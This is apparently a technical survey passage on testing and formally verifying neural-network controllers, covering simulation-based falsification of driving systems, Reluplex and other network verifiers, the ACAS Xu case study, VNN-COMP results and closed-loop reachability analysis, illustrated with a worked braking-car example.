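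Two runs with the same starting speed (27 mph), distance (45 m) and brightness isolate the effect of the classifier. With the other car in the middle of the road, the value was −23.86. When Dreossi and colleagues moved that car to the right, where they expected AlexNet to recognise it, the value rose to 9.09. This is better evidence than the first two starts, which differ in both speed and distance.

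Inception-v3 made one isolated error, on a car 4.88 m away, among many correct classifications. The braking system relies on its radar at that distance, so the error had no effect. An engineer therefore cannot infer how often the vehicle will crash from the classifier's error rate, because some errors do not affect the vehicle and some starting conditions lead to a collision even with a perfect classifier.

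In a second study, the car drove in a simulator from the online school Udacity and had to brake for cows. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 images and validated it on another 200, where its accuracy was 0.95, or about ten errors. This time they skipped the two imaginary classifiers and directly sampled the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel. They found a cluster of scenes that the network misclassified, and in most of the simulations they ran with such images, the car hit the cow. Average accuracy does not show whether errors are spread thinly or concentrated in one kind of scene, where the car may fail every time.

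Both studies are demonstrations on small examples. The researchers chose the three scene parameters by hand, so the search could not find a failure that requires rain or a second car. In the highway study, they also defined by hand which image belongs to which distance. The image search tests still images one at a time, whereas a real system processes a stream of them and may recover from an error.

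The method also proves nothing when it finds no failure, since the network may still be wrong between the sampled points. Dreossi and colleagues suggest turning the method into a proof by verifying the two simplified systems and then covering the whole region of uncertainty. The proof would also have to show that a classifier that is right in one frame and wrong in the next can't do more damage than one that is always wrong. This is easy to show for the braking car over three seconds, because the gap can't close faster than it does without braking, but a more complicated controller might overreact to an obstacle that appears and disappears.

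### Searching whole driving scenarios

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) searched the closed loop directly instead of beginning with still images, in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Most work at the time tested only the learned component, as Xiang and colleagues noted in their survey. The tool, Sim-ATAV, uses the robot simulator Webots to move the vehicles and draw the front camera's view. The neural network SqueezeDet finds cars and pedestrians in each image, a simple controller brakes or steers, and the simulator draws the next image from the car's new position.

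In the test scenario, the car drives down a street between parked vehicles while a pedestrian steps out, crosses and turns back. The scenario has sixteen parameters, including the colours and models of five vehicles, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and whether there is fog. Three are continuous, and even with only four values for each of those, there are 31.25 billion combinations of all sixteen. An optimiser also has no gradient to follow between car colours.

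Tuncali and colleagues therefore began with a covering array, a technique from software testing. A two-way covering array is a short list of tests in which every pair of values of any two parameters occurs together at least once. For instance, at least one test has both fog and a white shirt, and at least one has both a white shirt and a slow pedestrian. This scenario has 2,562 such pairs, and 47 tests cover them all because each test covers 120 at once. The method relies on most faults depending on only a few parameters. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures. Whether neural networks fail in the same way is an open question, and a two-way array can miss a failure that needs three particular colours at once.

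After the 47 tests, Sim-ATAV takes the most promising ones, keeps their colours and other discrete values fixed, and adjusts their continuous parameters by simulated annealing. Collisions were easy to find in this scenario, so the search targeted robustness values near zero, where the car barely hits or barely misses something, to show engineers where safe behaviour ends. In 20 trials of 200 simulations each, the combined method came closer to zero on average than a covering array followed by random search, which did better than random search alone.

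A later version added radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) ran 195 covering-array tests of another scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, in which the car used only its camera. The car violated the no-collision requirement in 67 of them. Starting from seven tests that the car had passed, simulated annealing found five more violations within 300 further simulations.

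Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. The car's speed ranged up to 30 m/s, and the scenario placed the car 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 m/s that is 42 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop, so at top speed the outcome might depend on whether the pedestrian had walked clear. To separate such cases from faults in perception, the 2019 version can also test the requirement that no system failure follow shortly after a sensor fault. The covering array violated this requirement in 67 tests as well, which suggests that the detector had failed shortly before every collision. The timing alone does not prove that the detector caused the collisions. Tuncali and colleagues also used a deliberately simple controller, so the counts are weak evidence about production cars.

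### Scenic and VerifAI

Someone still has to specify which scenes are allowed, because if a program places twelve cars on a road at random, some face sideways and others overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing scenes that make sense. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one. For example, the line "Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)" places a car 20 to 40 m ahead and at most 10 m to either side, facing along the road unless the user specifies otherwise. Users can add conditions, such as requiring that one car be visible from another.

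Scenic samples a scene by generating candidates and discarding those that break a condition. It first removes positions that can't work, such as those where part of a car would stick out beyond the road, which can cut the number of candidates by a factor of three or more. In the scenarios Fremont and colleagues tried, each scene needed at most a few hundred candidates and took a few seconds. If no scene can satisfy the conditions, the sampling never ends.

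Fremont et al. used Scenic to test the object detector SqueezeDet on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. At noon in sunshine, precision was 85.7% and recall was 94.3%. At midnight in the rain, precision fell to 72.8%, but recall fell only to 92.8%. The detector missed few additional cars in bad conditions, but many more of its reports matched no car. In an emergency braking system, these errors might cause needless braking more than collisions, although detection scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

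Scenic can also help repair a detector. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 existing images from the game, then replaced 5% of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Across eight training runs, average precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, with no loss on ordinary scenes. The standard deviations between runs were 6.1 and 3.2 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

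*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit from the same Berkeley group that connects Scenic to closed-loop falsification. The user supplies a simulator, the system under test, a Scenic program and a requirement. VerifAI draws a scene, runs it in the simulator and scores the resulting trace. Several of its search methods, including Bayesian optimisation, use that score to choose the next scene. VerifAI also stores the counterexamples in a table with one column per scene parameter, which makes it easier to see values common to many failures.

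In one test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 m. The search could vary the objects' positions and directions, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the approaching car. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

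Engineers can act on that result more easily than on a pattern of altered pixels, because they can add images of cones in front of orange cars to the training set. In another experiment, a network that balanced a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled configurations, although it had trained on 100,000 attempts.

The first version of Scenic could describe only how a scene begins. *Scenic* (2020) extended the language to describe how cars and pedestrians behave over time. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applied VerifAI to an experimental Boeing system, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) ran Scenic scenarios in simulation and then on a real car.

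### Rendered and generated scenes in 2025 and 2026

Scenic is still in use. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares large and small language models at writing Scenic programs for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA builds its images from hand-made 3D models, and *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, points out that the images look noticeably different from what a real camera sees. A detector could fail in such a simulator and work on the road, or the reverse.

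Many newer simulators reconstruct real places from recordings. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly draw as seen from a new position. This makes closed-loop testing possible, since the images have to change when the car brakes or steers. *OmniSCS* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits both the appearance and the movements of other road users in reconstructed scenes and runs the loop at 13 steps per second. *DecoupleGS* (2026) also uses Gaussian splatting to test driving systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions.

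Searching these realistic scenes remains difficult. An optimiser could use information about how a small change in another car's path affects the chance of a collision, but for a camera-based system this effect has to be computed through the program that renders the video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls that computation infeasible and instead trains a substitute that imitates the driving system, much as Synthify replaced a neural controller with a faster program. Two driving systems were each trained further on just 50 scenes generated against them, and their collision rates roughly halved in closed-loop tests. Each system improved most on the scenes generated against it, so a library of difficult scenes from one system may be less useful for another.

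Generative models can also propose the scenes themselves. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) describes AdvScene, which generates starting positions for traffic but not camera images. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scenes that lead to dangerous encounters in simulation. Like the classical falsification tools, AdvScene can treat the driving system as a black box. *SafeGen* (2026) inserts pedestrians and other vulnerable road users into real driving videos. This footage looks more realistic than a game engine's images, but a recorded video can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

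When a network fails on a generated image, the cause may be a flaw in the image. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) addresses this problem for networks that map the road from camera images. Its tool, MIRAGE, generates altered driving scenes that cause mapping errors. AI models that were not told which images were altered rated 79.9 to 84.4% of the altered images as realistic, compared with 96.5 to 98.5% of the unaltered ones. The same kinds of mapping error occurred on unaltered recordings, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness than the realism ratings because no generator was involved.

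## Verifying the network on its own

Falsification can't provide proofs, so some researchers left out the plant and studied the network alone. They asked whether every input in a given set produces an output in a permitted set.

For the braking car, the property to verify is that the network brakes at 4 m/s² or more for all gaps from 21 to 24 m and all speeds from 8 to 11 m/s. The quantity z = 2v − 0.5d ranges from 16 − 12 = 4, at the lowest speed and widest gap, to 22 − 10.5 = 11.5, at the highest speed and narrowest gap. The braking equals z up to z = 8 and stays at 8 beyond that, so it is at least 4 m/s² throughout this range.

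Nobody can do this by hand for a network with hundreds of neurons. A verification program instead searches the set for an input whose output breaks the requirement. The counterexample here is that single input, rather than a whole trace. If the program can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

### Why the problem is hard

If each ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear and the search becomes a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. But each added neuron can double the number of on-off combinations, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2 × 10^90 of them.

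Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would yield algorithms for all. Their proof starts from another problem in this class, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "A or B or not C". It turns the clauses into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

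- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and otherwise 0.
- The last neuron adds up the n clauses and outputs n only if all of them hold.

A fast program for deciding whether this network can output n would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the proof also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by adding neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this excludes none of those values. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are zero, which the requirement permits. They replaced the expression with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which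 is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

NP-completeness also requires that every "yes" answer can be confirmed with a short piece of evidence. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the evidence, but did not show that it can be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off states of the neurons, since a linear program can then check the rest. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended this result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

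These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built from logic problems, and every practical method depends on not having to check most of the cases.

### Splitting cases inside a linear-programming search

The dedicated tools before 2017 could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues developed, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum that goes in and one for the output, and at first treats them as unrelated. It then works as follows:

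1. Adjust the values until all linear equations hold and every variable is in its allowed range. If this is impossible, the current case contains no counterexample.
2. Look for a neuron whose output differs from max(0, sum). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample.
3. Repair such a neuron by changing its sum or its output, and return to step 1, because the repair may have pushed another variable out of range.
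4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.

Suppose Reluplex searches the braking car's network for an input that gives braking below 4 m/s². At a gap of 24 m and a speed of 8 m/s, the two neurons' sums are 4 and −4, so their outputs should be 4 and 0. Outputs of 3 and 0 would satisfy all the linear equations and give a braking of 3, but the first output is wrong. Correcting it to 4 raises the braking to 4, which is no longer below the limit. Reluplex can bring the braking back to 3 by raising the second output to 1, but that output should be 0.

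More repairs don't help, so the algorithm splits on the second neuron. If the neuron is off, the braking equals z, which is at least 4. If it is on, the braking is z − (z − 8) = 8. The braking is at least 4 in both cases, which proves the property.

Reluplex also uses the linear equations to narrow the variables' ranges as it searches. If a neuron's sum can only be positive, the neuron must be on, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the narrowed ranges determined whether the rest were on or off.

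The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, where complete means that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, so the implementation uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. Every 5,000 pivots (the basic step of the simplex method), the program measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that this safeguard does not guarantee soundness.

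### Handing the cases to an integer solver

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. One whole-number variable per neuron is enough to describe a ReLU network exactly. Let x be a neuron's weighted sum, y its output, a a variable that is 0 or 1, and M a constant larger than any value x or y can take. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≤ M·a, x ≤ M·a, and −M(1 − a) ≤ y − x ≤ M(1 − a).

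If a = 1, the last constraint forces y = x, and the neuron is on. If a = 0, y must be zero and x can't be positive, so the neuron is off. An off-the-shelf solver can then search by first letting each a take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and branching into a = 0 and a = 1 where that isn't enough. Like Reluplex, the method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic and may have to check exponentially many cases.

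Its speed depends on M. If M is 1,000, a value of a = 0.01 lets the braking car's second neuron output as much as 10, although its true output never exceeds 3.5 for the inputs considered here. Solving the fractional problem then gives almost no information about the network. It helps to compute tight ranges for the neurons first and use them instead of one huge constant.

Katz and colleagues encoded eight simple questions about 300-neuron aircraft networks in this form and ran the commercial solver Gurobi on them, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting cases. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two questions each and two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. All eight questions had a counterexample,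 however, so the comparison shows how fast Reluplex finds one, not how fast it completes a proof. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied the integer approach to adversarial examples, and current tools still use a version of it.

### Propagating bounds and splitting where they are loose

The third approach computes a range for each neuron instead of exact values. It works layer by layer until it has a range for the output.

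With simple intervals, the braking car's first neuron outputs between 4 and 11.5. The second receives z − 8, which lies between −4 and 3.5, so it outputs between 0 and 3.5. The braking is the first output minus the second, so the intervals give a lower bound of 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. It combines two outputs that cannot occur together, since the first neuron outputs 4 only when z = 4 and the second outputs 3.5 only when z = 11.5.

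Linear relaxations avoid some of this loss by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The first neuron is always on here, so its output is exactly z. The second neuron's output is 0 at z = 4 and 3.5 at z = 11.5, and between these points it never rises above the line joining them, 3.5(z − 4)/7.5. The braking is therefore at least z − 3.5(z − 4)/7.5. This bound is smallest at z = 4, where it equals 4, which proves the property without splitting.

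Straight-line bounds can also be too loose when the input set is larger. For gaps of 21 to 40 m and the same speeds, z runs from −4 to 11.5, and both neurons can be on or off. Suppose the tool must prove that the network never outputs negative braking. The best lower bound it can get from straight lines is about −0.9 m/s², although the true minimum is 0. The tool then splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, the second is off too and the braking is 0. If it is on, z is at least 0 and the second neuron outputs at most 3.5z/11.5, so the braking is at least 8z/11.5, which is never negative.

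This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. A tool can split on a neuron's state, as here, or divide the input set into smaller pieces, which works well when there are few inputs. The tool can stop splitting a case once its bounds prove the property, so tighter bounds can greatly reduce the number of cases.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Cost for n ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
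| Reluplex | In exact arithmetic | Yes | Up to 2^n linear programs |
| Mixed-integer encoding | In exact arithmetic | Yes | Up to 2^n linear programs |
| Intervals or linear relaxations alone | If rounding is controlled | No | Intervals cost about as much as two runs of the network, and relaxations cost more but stay polynomial |
| Bounds with splitting | If rounding is controlled | Yes, for ReLU networks | A bound computation per case, with up to 2^n cases |

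### The ACAS Xu networks

The 300-neuron networks came from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers scored every combination of situation and advisory, producing hundreds of gigabytes of scores. They downsampled these by a factor of 180 to get the 2 GB table that Julian and colleagues compressed. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

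Julian and colleagues' first network fit in memory but took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 per 10,000, about the same as the table's 1.472. An earlier version of the 45 networks had a rate of 1.846, so compressing the table did not guarantee similar performance. Julian and colleagues named Reluplex as a way to obtain guarantees that simulations can't provide.

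Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on these networks, which each have five inputs and six hidden layers. The times below are for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 (low scores are good) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. In the same situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
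| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. The same holds if it is flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. If it is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
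| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. For a far-away intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" even after "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

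Reluplex proved the property for 130 of 171 network-property pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 undecided. The proofs for property 1 alone took more than 1.5 million case splits, but the deepest chain of nested splits involved an average of 47 of the 300 neurons.

In the counterexample to property 8, an intruder was behind the drone and flying in nearly the same direction. The network advised one of the three turns that the property rules out, while the original table did not. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 reflected the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the specification needed correcting instead of the networks.

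These proofs were about networks meant for aircraft, and they covered far larger networks than earlier tools could handle. However, the input sets were often narrow. Property 5 covers only distances of 250 to 400 feet and a range of intruder headings about 0.3 degrees wide. Wider sets can take much longer to verify. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advisory could change when each of the five numbers in a single input changed by at most δ. For one such input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1.

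### A correct network in an unsafe loop

None of the ten properties covers collisions. Property 3 guarantees that the drone receives an alert when another aircraft is close ahead. Whether the drone then avoids it depends on how both aircraft move, which Reluplex does not model. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with one that analyses the aircraft's motion.

The braking car shows that a proven property of the network does not guarantee that the car keeps its distance. The run that starts 40 m from the obstacle at 18 m/s passes through the verified set of distances and speeds after one second, and the network brakes at 8 m/s² there, as proved. The car still creeps to within 4 m of the obstacle by second 6, because the network later stops braking in states that the property does not cover.

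Proving a property for every possible input does not solve this problem. For all gaps and speeds, the network also brakes whenever the car would reach the obstacle in less than four seconds at its current speed. The network satisfies this seemingly reasonable safety rule throughout the run that ends too close to the obstacle. Discovering that the rule is too weak requires following the car's motion, which this kind of verification leaves out.

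Proofs about the network are still useful. If an engineer has first worked out by other means that full braking in certain states keeps the car safe, a verifier can check that the network brakes fully in those states.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Verification tools for networks have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe 25 benchmarks and rank seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are still too loose. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer program with tight precomputed ranges. NeuralSAT, in second place, is closer to Reluplex because it searches the way logic solvers do and learns from contradictions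 which combinations of cases to skip. PyRAT, in third place, propagates zonotopes, which are many-sided symmetric shapes that preserve some of the links between neurons.

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. There are now 186 instances because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

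VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is at the other end of the scale. Parameter count can be a misleading measure of difficulty, because difficulty also depends on the input set. Some of the VGGNet questions allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values in the image. The competition's two vision transformers, a newer and more complicated type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

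One benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter to make networks harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. The program rewrites each network so that it has more neurons whose bounds don't determine whether they are active or inactive.

Another benchmark handles camera images by placing an image generator in front of the network under test. The combined network takes five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, and a tool checks whether the distance estimated from the generated image stays close to the true distance. This avoids describing images pixel by pixel, but a proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

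Verification tools can contain bugs. When one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the claim is right. The competition organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. The 2025 competition also had two benchmarks with known answers. One contains only properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is probably an error. The other uses the 3-SAT construction from the NP-completeness proof to build networks from 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't.

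*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University that had not competed in 2025, came second, and PyRAT came third. A new specification language can express questions about several networks or several runs of the same one, such as whether any two similar inputs can produce very different outputs.

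The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier editions, they accepted inputs slightly outside the specified set to allow for rounding. A property can be true on the set and false just outside it, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the set. If the output violated the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not treat its answer as evidence against another tool's proof.

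These questions all concern a network's output for given inputs. In a 2026 report on a sister competition, Sasaki et al. call the two events complementary because theirs covers what happens when a network controls a moving system.

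## Reachability: enclosing every run of the closed loop

Reachability analysis follows the network and the plant together, for a whole set of starting states at once. In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) define the reachable sets by a recursion:

R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ)

Here X₀ is the set of starting states, and f carries out one control step of the network and the plant. Most tools compute over-approximations of these sets as follows:

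1. Take the set of all allowed starting states as the current set.
2. Find a set that contains every action the network can output for states in the current set.
3. Find a set that contains every state the plant can reach in one control period from the current set under those actions.
4. Check whether this new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does, the attempt fails.
5. Otherwise make it the current set and return to step 2, until the horizon.

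Step 2 is the problem of bounding a network in isolation. If the plant follows a differential equation, step 3 must also enclose the states between two control steps, since a car can hit something halfway through a control period. Tools therefore divide each period into short time steps and compute an enclosure for each. The resulting sequence of sets is called a flowpipe.

A flowpipe that stays clear of the unsafe states proves the model safe up to the horizon, but an overlap proves nothing.

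### The braking car in boxes

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable its own range. Suppose the braking car starts 40 m from the obstacle at any speed from 16 to 19 m/s and must keep a gap of at least 5 m for three seconds.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 16 to 19 | 8 |
| 1 | 21 to 24 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 10 to 16 | 0 to 7 | not needed |
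| 3 | 3 to 16 | not needed | not needed |

The last gap can be as small as 3 m in this calculation, so the boxes do not prove the requirement. In the real runs, the gap after three seconds is between 7 and 12 m.

The error comes from combining values that never occur together. The speed of 7 m/s at second 2 comes from travelling at 11 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², but the network brakes at 4 m/s² only when the car is 24 m away and travelling at 8 m/s. At 11 m/s it brakes at 8 m/s². The box at second 1 also contains a gap of 24 m at a speed of 11 m/s, although in every real run the gap and the speed at that moment add up to 32. The next step also starts from these impossible states, so the error tends to grow with each step.

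One remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each part separately. Starting speeds from 16 to 17.5 m/s give final gaps of 7.5 to 15.75 m, and speeds from 17.5 to 19 m/s give 6.75 to 11.5 m. The gaps at earlier times are also all larger than 5 m, which completes the proof. Splitting takes little computation with one uncertain variable, but halving the range of each of twelve variables would produce 4,096 parts.

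The proof covers only three seconds, and the verified set includes the run that starts at 18 m/s and comes too close at second 6. A proof with no time limit needs a different kind of argument.

### Star sets

A tool can avoid impossible combinations by describing the gap, the speed and the braking with the same variable. Let s be the car's starting speed. After one second, the gap is 40 − s and the speed is s − 8, so the network computes

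z = 2(s − 8) − 0.5(40 − s) = 2.5s − 36.

The first neuron is on for every s from 16 to 19. The second switches on at s = 17.6, which gives two cases:

- For s up to 17.6, the braking is 2.5s − 36 and the gap after three seconds is 20 − 0.5s, between 11.2 and 12 m.
- For s from 17.6, the braking is 8 and the gap after three seconds is 64 − 3s, between 7 and 11.2 m.

Together these are exactly the true gaps of 7 to 12 m. This calculation uses star sets, which Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) applied to closed loops in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. A star set consists of all points

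c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the last condition is a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α. In the example, c is (40, 0), the only vector is (0, 1), and α is the starting speed, with 16 ≤ α ≤ 19. A layer's weighted sums change the centre and the vectors but leave the inequalities alone. A ReLU that can be on or off splits the star in two and adds an inequality to each part. The network's output depends on the same coefficients as the state, so the tool can combine the two exactly when the plant is linear.

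A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each range independently from −1 to 1. It takes less computation than a general star, but it can't represent the extra inequality from a ReLU, so tools usually add a vector to cover the resulting error. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of coefficients, so its boundary can be curved.

Because the number of stars can grow quickly from step to step, Tran and colleagues' tool, NNV, has a faster mode that replaces all the stars after each control step with the smallest box around them. For the braking car, that box is again 21 to 24 m and 8 to 11 m/s at second 1. But within the next step, the tool still computes speed minus braking jointly, which gives a speed of 1.25 to 4 m/s instead of 0 to 7. The final gap is 6 to 14.75 m, which is enough to prove the requirement without splitting the starting speeds.

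Tran and colleagues tested both modes on an emergency braking system with a controller trained in the CARLA driving simulator. The controller had 80 hidden neurons and output a braking force, and a second network with 80 neurons converted that force and the car's speed into an acceleration. The car started 97 to 97.5 m from an obstacle with an initial speed of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, and the system ran 15 control steps per second.

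Boxes and ordinary polyhedra became too loose after two steps, because the second network takes both force and speed as inputs, and those methods had lost the relationship between the two. NNV computed 50 steps in 831 seconds with exact stars and in 104 seconds with its faster mode. The two modes produced almost the same sets. The team proved that for 60 steps, or four seconds, the time to a collision stays longer than the time needed for full braking. In a simulation from a similar start, however, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, 1.88 m from the obstacle, so the proof covers less than half of such a stop.

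In a second test, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the distance between them must stay above a limit for five seconds. The plant has six state variables, and air drag makes it slightly nonlinear. NNV handles nonlinear plants with CORA, a reachability tool that replaces the equations with linear ones over short time steps and adds a bound on the error.

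Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting positions, 90 to 110 m, into ten intervals. A controller with five layers of 20 neurons passed verification on all ten, which took about five minutes per interval. A controller with ten such layers passed only on the five intervals from 100 to 110 m, and one of the other intervals took more than an hour. Random simulations found no violation for any of the controllers at starting positions between 70 and 110 m, so the missing proofs may be due to loose enclosures.

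### Polynomials with an error bound

For nonlinear plants, the tool Flow* uses Taylor models. A Taylor model describes a state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. If a tool also replaces the network with a polynomial and an error interval, it can describe states throughout the entire loop in terms of the same starting values.

At second 1, the braking car's network outputs z when z is at most 8, and 8 otherwise, where z ranges from 4 to 11.5. Over this range, the line 8z/15 + 2.8 stays within 0.94 of the output. Substituting z = 2.5s − 36 and following the car through the remaining steps gives a final gap of 39.6 − 5s/3, give or take 0.94 m. For starting speeds s of 16 to 19 m/s, the gap is between 6.9 and 13.9 m. This bound is looser than the one from exact stars, but it proves the requirement without splitting anything.

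Sherlock, from the University of Colorado, works this way. At each control step, it fits a polynomial to the network over the current set, bounds the largest error using mixed-integer programs, and passes the result to Flow*. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), from the first competition for closed loops with neural controllers, reports for Sherlock that a quadratic polynomial was within 0.06 of a 300-neuron network and 0.03 of a 500-neuron one. Even a large network may thus behave simply over a small set of states, so its number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard the closed loop is to enclose.

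The bottleneck also varied. Sherlock's own part took 88% of the time for the 300-neuron controller of a cart on a spring, while Flow*'s analysis of the plant took 97% for the 500-neuron controller of a car.

*ReachNN* (2019) uses Bernstein polynomials instead of a fitted polynomial. For an input x scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n for a function f is

B(x) = Σ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to n,

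where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula requires only the network's outputs at evenly spaced inputs, so the network can use ReLU, sigmoid or other activation functions. The tool still needs a bound on the error, for example from the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply its output can change.

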